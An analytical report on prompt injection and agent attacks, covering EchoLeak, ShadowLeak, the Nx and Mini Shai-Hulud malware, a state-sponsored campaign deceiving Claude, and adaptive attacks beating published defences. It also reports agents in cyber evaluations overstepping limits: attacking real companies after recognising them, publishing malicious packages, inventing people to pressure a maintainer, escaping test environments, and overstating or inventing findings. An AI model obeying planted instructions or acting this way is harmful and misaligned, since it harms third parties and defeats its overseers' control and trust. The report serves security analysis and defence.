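Shi and colleagues think defenders should concentrate on the permission check. They argue that attackers will always find ways to corrupt a model's beliefs, and nobody can reliably verify how the model gets from a belief to an intention. But most existing permission checks are "belief-blind", meaning they don't account for where the beliefs behind an action came from.

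To correct this, the system would attach a label to everything the agent reads, recording its source, and carry the label forward. Every plan would have to list the beliefs it relies on. The system then computes trust from two quantities, the strength of the evidence, τ, which is between 0 and 1, and the status of the source, π:

- Trust is high if τ is at or above a chosen threshold θ and π is "attested" or "verified".
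- Trust is low in every other case.

The rule forbids a high-risk action if the plan immediately before it cites any low-trust belief. The paper proves that a system that meets these requirements can't take a high-risk action based on a low-trust source. Meeting them is difficult, because something has to score the evidence and track which beliefs produced which plan inside a model that mixes all of its input together. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on strong assumptions, and they present the mismatch as a way to organise known failures, without claiming that it is their only cause.

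The rule works very well for the refund agent in some cases and poorly in others. If the agent is about to send an order to a stranger's email address that came from a ticket, the source of the address is enough to justify stopping. Refunds are harder because the honest report of a cracked teapot and the false report of a broken lamp both come from unverified customers. The rule stops both refunds if the shop classes refunds as high-risk, and allows both if it classes refunds under $150 as low-risk. Better authorisation can take into account that a claim is unverified, but it can't determine whether the claim is true.

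The analysis still weakens the argument that a coerced agent has no flaw. Even if only correctable defects count as vulnerabilities, and nobody can correct the model, the authorisation around it has a correctable defect. Tymshare's operating system had the same defect, because it checked the compiler's licence but not who had chosen the file name.

### EchoLeak and the CVE system

Institutions have had to rule on such cases without waiting for agreement on the theory. The best-known ruling concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a way to extract data from it, which they called EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account,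 and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give an academic one. In outline, it worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions that seemed to be meant for the human reader. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection did not flag it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information into the address of an image in its answer.
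4. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which delivered the information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything.

Two more controls should have stopped this. Copilot removes external links from its answers, and the browser loads images only from approved domains, but the researchers found a gap in each.

Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with more authority than the person who starts it. EchoLeak therefore closely resembles the compiler incident, because Copilot was authorised to read the organisation's files and the outsider who sent the email was not. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a commentary that takes its title from Ravia's report, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

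Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability and assigned it CVE-2025-32711, an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which lists publicly known flaws in particular products. The record, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, describes the flaw as "Ai command injection" and gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the damage reached beyond the component at fault and slightly affected the integrity of data, while the national database judged that neither was true. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

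Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and customers had nothing to install. Few details of the changes are public. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the kind of link involved from outside content, and the patches "reportedly" added options to restrict its use of external communications. These changes close routes for getting data out, but they would not stop a model from following a stranger's instructions. Microsoft describes taking the same approach to an earlier leak through images, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. It blocked the technique for getting data out and then looked for variants.

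EchoLeak is therefore weaker evidence about steering than its fame suggests. Ravia describes the main attack as a chain of three distinct vulnerabilities, some of them conventional. Under the four-question test, Copilot was within its permissions when it read the mailbox, but the leak also got an external link past a filter meant to remove it. That broke a rule, so the incident as a whole counts as compromise. We can't infer from the CVE whether Microsoft would have classed the steering alone as a vulnerability.

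ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, comes closer to pure coercion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a user who had connected the feature to Gmail and received an email with hidden text. The text directed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that included that information. The agent was meant to search the inbox and visit web pages. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025 and a fix followed in early August, so OpenAI evidently thought the behaviour needed correcting, even though the agent had used its tools in the ordinary way.

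### How the catalogue and the vendors classify steering

MITRE has had a specific entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, since November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to confuse user input with the developer's directives. MITRE allows the entry's use for real vulnerabilities, so it accepts that steering can be one. By August 2026, GCVE's *CWE-1427* listed 19 vulnerabilities. One, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, let an injected prompt bypass the step where a user consents to a command. Another let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of private issues from GitLab, a software development platform.

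The number is a poor guide to how common the problem is. EchoLeak isn't among the 19 because its current record uses CWE-74, a general category for injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record, listed it under CWE-77, command injection, in August 2025. The classification changed within a year, and neither category mentions language models.

MITRE's guidance may explain some of this. In a note on CWE-1427, the catalogue's main entry for steering, MITRE warns that a different entry may be needed for jailbreaking, or when a prompt includes third-party material that the developer should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". EchoLeak was an indirect injection. The entry's scope is therefore least clear for the cases that matter most for agents.

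The entry also differs from David C's view of what developers can achieve. Its title refers to "improper neutralization", which implies that proper neutralisation is possible, and it rates sanitising user input as a highly effective mitigation. Sanitising works for the entry's first example, a chatbot that compares two catalogue entries by number, because a program can reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits, but a customer's complaint has no fixed format to check. In the entry's longer description, MITRE concedes that a model often has no way to tell malicious language from legitimate language.

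Vendors' rulings have the most practical effect because vendors often assign CVE numbers for their own products, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Microsoft's stated test is security impact, as set out in its "AI bug bar". Not everyone finds its results consistent. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, reported a way to get data out of Microsoft Copilot Chat without the user clicking anything. Checkmarx says Microsoft did not commit to a fix because the behaviour "wasn't considered a vulnerability". It expected Microsoft not to fix a one-click version either.

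This is only the researchers' account, and Microsoft may have seen a difference in what the attacker had to control or whose data was at stake. But the behaviour appears to have much in common with EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored at 9.3. Checkmarx contrasts it with Google's treatment of the same route. Google says that Gemini is designed not to display images from external addresses, so the zero-click part of EchoLeak does not apply to it. If Checkmarx is right, Microsoft left the route open in at least one product.

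### What the label changes

The most immediate effect is on disclosure. Because Microsoft accepted EchoLeak as a vulnerability, Aim kept the details private for about five months, until there was a fix, and customers then had a CVE number to look up. When a vendor calls the behaviour intended, researchers have little reason to wait, and customers may learn of it only if they read the researchers' blog. But a CVE record can be uninformative. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reproduces the record of a later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, again with a score of 9.3. The record mentions command injection and information disclosure, but a reader can't tell from it whether the attacker steered the model or exploited an ordinary bug.

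Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once, but an organisation that runs its own copy of GitLab has to replace any version that GitLab's record lists as affected with a corrected one. In both cases, "patched" has a narrower meaning than it does for SQL injection, because the vendor has closed a known route from outside text to harm but the model is probably about as easy to steer as before. A security team that marks the issue as resolved should record which route the vendor closed.

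Bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, also depend on whether steering is labelled a vulnerability. Under a test like Microsoft's, a researcher would earn nothing for showing only that a model obeys a stranger's email, but would have a claim after showing that the email makes data leave the organisation. This usefully encourages researchers to look for complete attack routes, though it gives them less reason to report a steering weakness that is harmless today and will become dangerous when the vendor adds a new tool.

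The label also affects who bears the risk. A vendor that accepts a vulnerability takes on the work of fixing it, but customers are exposed in the meantime. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak, so for those months customers carried a risk they could neither see nor reduce. If the vendor rejects the label, the risk stays with whoever deployed the agent. David C advises risk owners to assume that no product or appliance will ever remove all of it.

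The shop that owns the refund agent is mostly in this position. A model developer is unlikely to issue a patch because a customer lied about a lamp. The shop can fix its own part of the problem cheaply, for example by having the payment service send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. It would still occasionally lose $90 to a customer who lies, as shops with human staff do.

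## Cases that do not fit one category

The invented attacks on the refund agent are easy to classify because each has one attacker, one victim and one harmful step. Recorded incidents often have several steps, and sometimes it is unclear who owns the agent or whether anyone was attacking it. The four-question test still helps, mainly by showing which step or party makes an incident hard to classify.

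### A customer who only lies

A ticket that falsely reports a broken $90 lamp is coercion under the four questions, even though it contains no instruction to the agent. It is also fraud by the customer, and "coercion" describes how the customer got the shop's system to pay.

Whether both labels apply depends on how much evidence the shop requires. If its policy is to refund any item under $100 on the customer's word, because checking would cost more than the occasional false claim, a customer who lies still commits fraud. But the agent has done what the shop asked, so it is hard to argue that the refund went against the agent's purpose. If the policy instead requires a photograph of the damage, and the agent pays without one because the customer explains at length why they can't take one, the refund clearly goes against that purpose. A shop that writes down what evidence it requires can therefore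 treat some refunds as an accepted cost rather than as coercion.

### Malware that prompted its victims' own agents

Nx is a build system, a tool that programmers use to assemble and test their code. Its main package has about 4 million downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker began publishing malicious versions of Nx packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) traces the attack to a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows, which let the attacker steal the token the project used to publish new versions.

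Installing a malicious version ran the attacker's script, which worked on Mac and Linux machines. The script collected access tokens and other secrets itself. It also looked for three coding agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and ran any it found with a prompt to list files that might be worth stealing. It then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets from this first wave. Two days later, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

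The agents contributed less to this than early reports suggested. The security company Wiz first reported that the AI part had succeeded "in hundreds of cases". Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later analysis of data from more than a thousand victims, found stolen files in about 250 cases, under a quarter of the total. Those cases yielded more than 20,000 files but fewer than 100 valid secrets. GitGuardian examined 366 machines on which the malware had targeted an agent and found that the agent had written the list on only 95 of them.

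The attempts failed for several reasons. Only about half of the victims in Wiz's sample had one of the agents installed, and some of those agents had no working account or credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Default settings confined almost a quarter of the Gemini runs to the current project folder. Many other searches covered only the folder that held Nx itself and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

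The attacker also kept changing the prompt. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, identified four versions, published over about two hours, and ran each of them in Claude and Gemini on his own Mac. His success rates were:

| What the prompt asked for | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and key files | 0% | 100% |
| Text files, for a supposedly authorised security test | 100% | 50% |
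| Configuration files, as an ordinary file search | 20% | 0% |
| Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are rough because McCarty ran each prompt only a handful of times, and he seems to have reported two successes in five runs as 50%. One of his results also conflicts with the victims' data. The claim to be an authorised security test worked every time on his copy of Claude, but Wiz found that the words "penetration testing" led agents to refuse.

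Each affected machine as a whole counts as compromised, because the attacker copied credentials and they were no longer in their deployed state. Most victims' agents probably also broke a configured rule. These agents normally ask the user before taking certain actions, but the malware started them with options that switch those questions off. A developer who relied on the questions had set a limit, which the agent's search exceeded.

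However, the attacker had not altered the model or the agent's code. The agent received a request in the user's name and searched for files, which is an ordinary task for it. Kurmi describes the malware as "coercing" AI assistants. McCarty, interviewed in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), sees the attack as an extension of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on the victim's machine. If a developer had already switched off permission prompts for convenience, the file search, considered on its own, would count as coercion, because an intact agent would have done something it was allowed to do, against its owner's wishes. The category therefore depends on whether the investigator is classifying the machine or the agent.

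The permission questions were off and the attacker controlled the machine, so the model's judgement was almost the only safeguard against the search. It stopped a useful share of the attempts but was not reliable, because the attacker could reword the prompt and try again.

### An owner who deceives the agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

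The operators built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing whether a password worked, and gave the tasks to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude's training should have made it refuse to take part in an attack, so the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests.

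Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This estimate comes only from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but not what else the group did. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to enter a system, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

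By the four questions, this incident was neither compromise nor coercion of the agents. GTG-1002 owned the agents and had given them the tools they used, and their components were unchanged since the group deployed them. The agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the group wanted them to, so nothing went against the owner's purpose.

This verdict holds even though somebody plainly deceived the model, because the deception worked against Anthropic, which had trained Claude to refuse such tasks, rather than against the agent's owner. If an investigator substitutes Anthropic's purpose for the owner's, the four answers become "yes", "yes", "yes" and "no", which is the pattern for coercion. In NIST's terms, the deception was a jailbreak. The organisations that GTG-1002 broke into suffered ordinary intrusions, and it mattered little to them whether a person or an agent had tested the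 stolen passwords.

So a definition based on the owner's purpose protects only the owner. A measure that makes an agent follow its owner more faithfully, such as ranking the owner's instructions above text from a web page, would help the shop with its refunds. But it would have done nothing to stop GTG-1002, and might have made the agent more useful to the group. It would also have been hard to catch the attack by checking tool calls one at a time, because each task looked harmless. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

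### A support ticket and a dormant database flaw

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a laboratory demonstration in which researchers at the security company Trend Micro simulated a software company. The company's support agent reads customers' tickets from a database and replies in comments that the customers can see. The same database holds a table of authentication tokens, which the agent's account can read but customers can't.

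The agent reached the database through an MCP server, a connector that lets a model use an outside tool through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The connector was supposed to be read-only, but a flaw let a suitably written query leave that mode and make changes. Another security company, Datadog, had published the flaw in August 2025, a month after the connector's developers stopped supporting it. Copies remained available on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software, where the connector had more than 100,000 downloads.

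The researchers submitted a ticket that looked like a description of an internal procedure. The attack then took four steps:

1. The agent read the ticket, as its job required.
2. It read the table of tokens, which its permissions allowed.
3. It used the flaw to write the tokens into the ticket's comments, which the read-only rule forbade.
4. The researchers, playing the customer, opened the ticket and collected the tokens.

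The agent's reading of the table was coercion, because the connector correctly allowed a query that the company would never have wanted. The write was compromise, because it broke the configured read-only rule. The setup is slightly odd, since the company's instructions told the agent to reply in the comments even though the connector was supposed to block every change to the database. The write still counts as compromise because the instruction was only prose, while the read-only rule was something the connector was supposed to enforce.

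In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park sums up the effect of adding an agent: "The bug didn't change. Its reachability did." A customer who can only submit tickets cannot query the database, but the agent can, and it will act on what the customer writes. TrendAI goes further and argues that the flaw would not have been exploitable before AI agents. The comparison with the time before agents is weak, because the connector exists to give models access to a database, and there would have been little reason to install it without a model.

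TrendAI reported the problem to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed it two days later and then removed the software.

A second TrendAI demonstration needed no flaw. The agent read each new ticket and assigned it a priority, and its database account could make changes as well as read. A ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with a password the attacker had chosen. Customers could no longer log in or reset their passwords, as after a ransomware attack, but there was no malicious program for security software to find. The database allowed every command, so under the four questions this was coercion throughout. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket to get a reliable result. The demonstration they show used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, but they also reproduced the attack in other agents.

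Park calls this class of attack "return-to-tool" and defines it as indirect prompt injection in which the planted instruction makes an agent use its authorised tools against the party it serves. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older technique that assembles an attack from fragments of a program's own code. Return-to-tool overlaps heavily with agent coercion, but it excludes the lie about the lamp because no instruction was planted. It also includes the write to the comments, in which the agent used an approved tool to do something the owner had forbidden.

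### Instructions planted in configuration and memory

A ticket normally affects the agent only while the agent is handling it. Some attackers now plant text that an agent will load again in every later session. The worm Mini Shai-Hulud, which spreads through npm and other software registries, does this on developers' machines. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026), from a security company that analysed the worm, describes two methods:

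- The worm adds a command to an agent's settings file, in a place meant for routine start-up tasks. The harness runs the command at the start of every session.
- For agents that take standing instructions from a text file, the worm adds instructions in plain language. They direct the model to run the malware and not to mention it to the user.

The settings file is part of the harness's configuration, so the first method alters a component and therefore counts as compromise. The harness runs the command itself, without involving the model, so even a model that nobody could steer would offer no protection.

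The second method is also compromise, because the worm has rewritten the owner's written instructions, and those are a component too. This method changes only prose, so it works by steering the model, which has to read the text and act on it and might refuse to.

In later attacks, it is less clear what the owner deployed. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a related worm, Hades, that uses a stolen GitHub token to add agent configuration files to every project the victim can change. Another developer who copies one of those projects and opens it in a coding agent can set off the malware without installing anything. Fogel reports that Hades reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories in June 2026. According to *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (WorkOS, 2026), another wave began on 4 August after someone took over the GitHub account behind the keyv package.

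The second developer never chose those settings and may not know that the files exist. The files came with the project, as its README did, but the harness applies them as configuration, whereas it places the README in the prompt as material to read. If the harness loads a file as configuration, an investigator should therefore count that file as a component, whoever wrote it.

An agent's memory is harder to classify. Many agents can keep notes between sessions, and the owner expects the notes to change, so a changed note doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. Suppose the shop lets the refund agent keep such notes, and a customer's ticket persuades it to save one of these:

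- This customer's lamp arrived broken.
- Refund requests from this customer don't need checking.

The agent had permission to save either note, so getting it to do so was coercion. The first note is false and may mislead the agent again next week, but the agent will still treat it as a claim about one order. The second note works as a standing rule. Once the harness loads it at the start of later sessions, it has much the same effect as a line in the shop's own instructions, though the shop didn't write it. From then on, it makes sense to say that the attacker has altered a component.

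Roughly, then, lasting steering becomes compromise when the harness loads the planted text for later tasks and the model treats it as an instruction from the owner. This criterion is imprecise because models do not cleanly separate facts from instructions, and a false statement such as "the manager has approved this customer" could work as either. The distinction hardly matters for the clean-up, since somebody has to find and delete the planted text in both cases.

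Mini Shai-Hulud also tries to steer defenders' tools. Some companies use a language model to examine suspicious packages. Tenable found that the attackers had surrounded their code with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, so that a model reading the file would refuse to continue and the malware would escape analysis. If the scanner is an agent, this is coercion under the four questions, because the scanner is intact and is permitted to refuse, but refusing defeats its purpose. The same file can therefore coerce a company's scanner and compromise a developer's coding agent.

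### Agents that overstepped with no attacker

In July 2026, two organisations found that agents in their own security tests had acted against real targets. No outside party had steered the agents into doing this.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner company.

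The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had considered whether this was the real internet and wrongly convinced itself that it was not.
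- An internal research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different setup, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

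None of this was agent coercion or agent compromise, because there was no attacker. Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Neither category would fit the case of the OpenAI models that, according to Anthropic, used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment and then entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Those models broke a configured limit, but nobody had compromised them. From Hugging Face's side, the incident was an intrusion by the agents.

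The Anthropic incidents still resemble the false ticket about the lamp, because in both someone gives the agent a false statement and the agent takes an action that would have been reasonable if the statement were true. The customer lies, whereas Anthropic was mistaken about its own test. A log of the agent's actions may look much the same either way, so an investigator has to find out who supplied the false statement and what they knew.

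Specialists disagree about how much the models are to blame. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a similar view of the wider run of incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken routes their operators had not authorised.

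Mitchell's explanation fits the Mythos 5 run and most of the internal research model's run, in which the models took real systems for part of a simulation. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real system. It also doesn't explain part of the AISI incident. Some of AISI's prompts gave the agent the false impression that it couldn't finish the task within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended. AISI has not established what the agents believed about their surroundings, and ten runs under unusual conditions can't show how often agents would overstep in ordinary use.

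The AISI runs also show that it can be unclear who counts as an attacker. One agent tried to plant hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. If a stranger's coding assistant had obeyed, the agent would have been an attacker coercing that assistant. In another case, an agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The messages steered those later agents, but they came from a system with the same task and no evident intent to harm the later agents' owner. The four questions don't classify this case well, because answering them requires an investigator to tell an attacker from a cooperating agent.

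### From coercion to compromise and back

An attack that begins with coercion can end in compromise. The steered agent may reach a software flaw, as in the TrendAI demonstration, or get data past a faulty filter, as with EchoLeak. It may also give away a secret. Once the support agent had posted the tokens in a comment, anyone who copied them could have used them without the agent, like the thief with the shop's payment key. And if a ticket leads an agent to save a standing rule, that rule changes the agent's instructions for every later customer.

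Other attackers break in first and then use text to direct an agent. The Nx malware already controlled the developer's machine when it prompted the agents, and Mini Shai-Hulud must be running before it can rewrite an instruction file. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* describes an attacker who got into an AI coding tool's source repository and planted a command there. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said the command did not succeed in customers' environments.

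Wiz suggests that an attacker who can already run code might still use an agent because it makes malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, though less consistent. The loss of consistency can be large. In the Nx attack, the agents produced fewer than 100 valid secrets in Wiz's sample, while ordinary code in the same malware collected most of the roughly 2,000 that investigators verified.

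The worms spread through stolen GitHub tokens. The malware steals a developer's token and uses it to plant configuration files in shared projects. When a colleague's agent loads the files, the malware gets the colleague's token too and repeats the process. Every stage is compromise if the planted file contains a start-up command, but if it contains instructions in prose, the spread also depends on steering the colleague's agent.

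In these incidents, an investigator should ask the four questions about each step separately. Asking them about the incident as a whole would classify all of it as compromise because of a single broken rule, and the record would omit the coerced steps, which need different repairs. A company with TrendAI's setup could replace the faulty connector and record the compromise as fixed. But its agent would still read strangers' tickets and have access to the table of tokens, so an attacker would only need to write a ticket that gets the agent to send the tokens out in a permitted way.

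## How reliably agents can be steered

When every other part of an agent works properly, an attacker who can write a ticket still needs the model to follow the instructions in it. Researchers have measured success rates from 0% to 100%. The rate depends partly on the model, but much of the spread comes from differences in what the attacker knew, how many tries they had and what each test counted as success.

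### A public competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition with several model developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to steer 13 models. In each scenario, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the attacker wrote part of the material the agent was about to read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user.

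Attacks succeeded against every model tested, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates understate the risk to an owner because they count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals the harmful action. If the refund agent pays for an undamaged lamp, the shop loses $90 whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards. Counting all harmful actions, concealed or not, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. The rate for the more robust models, including Opus 4.5, was 1 to 3%. Although attackers had a success rate of only 0.5% per attempt against Opus 4.5, they broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which left about a third of the tasks open to a persistent attacker.

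In other ways, the rates are higher than attackers would achieve in everyday use. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone attacking the refund agent would have to guess the shop's instructions and tools. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. A customer can read the agent's reply and write again, which the competition did not test.

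More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers have proposed many ways to make models harder to steer, and often report attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such results usually come from replaying a fixed list of old attacks. They designed an attack for each of 12 published defences. In their automated attacks, a program proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand.

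Two of the 12 defences were aimed at jailbreaks. The results for the other ten, which the researchers tested against prompt injection, were:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
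| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the content distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

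A benchmark's ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, an earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, had reached a similar result on a smaller scale, with attacks that bypassed eight defences at success rates above 50%.

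Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample computing power, and their attack on the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a customer writing to a shop would not see. The results show that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but not how often an ordinary one will. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The texts that got past the detectors are more worrying for agent coercion, because many contained nothing obviously hostile. One read like a routine note about company policy and presented the harmful action as a step the policy required. A detector strict enough to catch it would also flag a lot of honest correspondence.

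How much an attacker can do also depends on whether they can practise on the target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested two attack methods in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat. A program checks afterwards whether the harmful action happened. In the more effective method, one model writes attacks, a second scores the agent's response, and the first revises the attack. This steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 45.2% of cases. The other method, which used the model's internal calculations, steered it in 24.1%.

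OpenAI's GPT-5 was much harder to steer. Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time, though the paper also gives a 30% rate for at least one success in four attempts. The two figures must come from different variants of the attack or different ways of counting, because four attempts at 5% each could succeed on at most 20% of tasks. Attacks developed on small models did not work on GPT-5.

Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern in their sample of successful attacks. None of the attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who wants to steer a strong model therefore probably has to practise on that model or one about as strong. This is a modest barrier, since developers sell access to most of these models.

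### Who appears to be asking

A model that refuses a request from one source may accept it from another. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models in agents that could run commands on a computer. In each test, the attacker's text asked the agent to unpack and run a malicious program. The share of models that gave in depended on how the request arrived:

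- 94.4%, or 17 of the 18, when a user typed it.
- 83.3%, or 15, when it was in a document that the agent retrieved.
- 100% when another agent passed it on.

These figures count models, not attempts, so they can't be compared with the competition's rates. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier. The figures are still useful for comparing sources, because models that had refused the request from a user or a document carried it out when it came from another agent. If the shop divided the refund agent's work between one agent that reads tickets and another that makes payments, a customer might find it easier to steer the payment agent through the ticket-reading agent than directly.

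OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also differ between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August 2026 update to the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write the attacks. Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, which is about 75 times as high. The two sets of attacks may not be equally difficult, but the gap is large enough that a low failure rate on one is poor evidence of a low rate on the other.

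A claim about jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how an agent built on Astra would treat a hostile email. For the refund agent, it also matters whether the harness gives the model a ticket as a user's message or as retrieved data, since the model may have been trained differently for each.

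Some tests report very high success rates for steering. Lan and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page whose title, description or text contained an attacker's instructions. The agent sent private data to the attacker in about 89% of 480 runs. The model was small, with about 7 billion parameters, and its prompt contained the private data and only minimal instructions. A current commercial model with proper instructions would very likely leak the data less often.

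In the same experiment, checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the agent leaked the data in a web request and then returned a normal summary. This result probably applies more widely, so a team that samples its agent's replies to customers could wrongly conclude that the model is refusing attacks. When the attacker split the data across several requests, the measured leak in any single request fell by 73%, enough to get past simple leak-prevention tools.

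### The best case for the model

Attack success rates against the best models have fallen quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from the Claude Opus 5 system card, which Anthropic published in July. The results come from a newer benchmark that came out of the Gray Swan competitions. According to TechFeed, this benchmark contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaces one on which Claude models were close to the best possible score.

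| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
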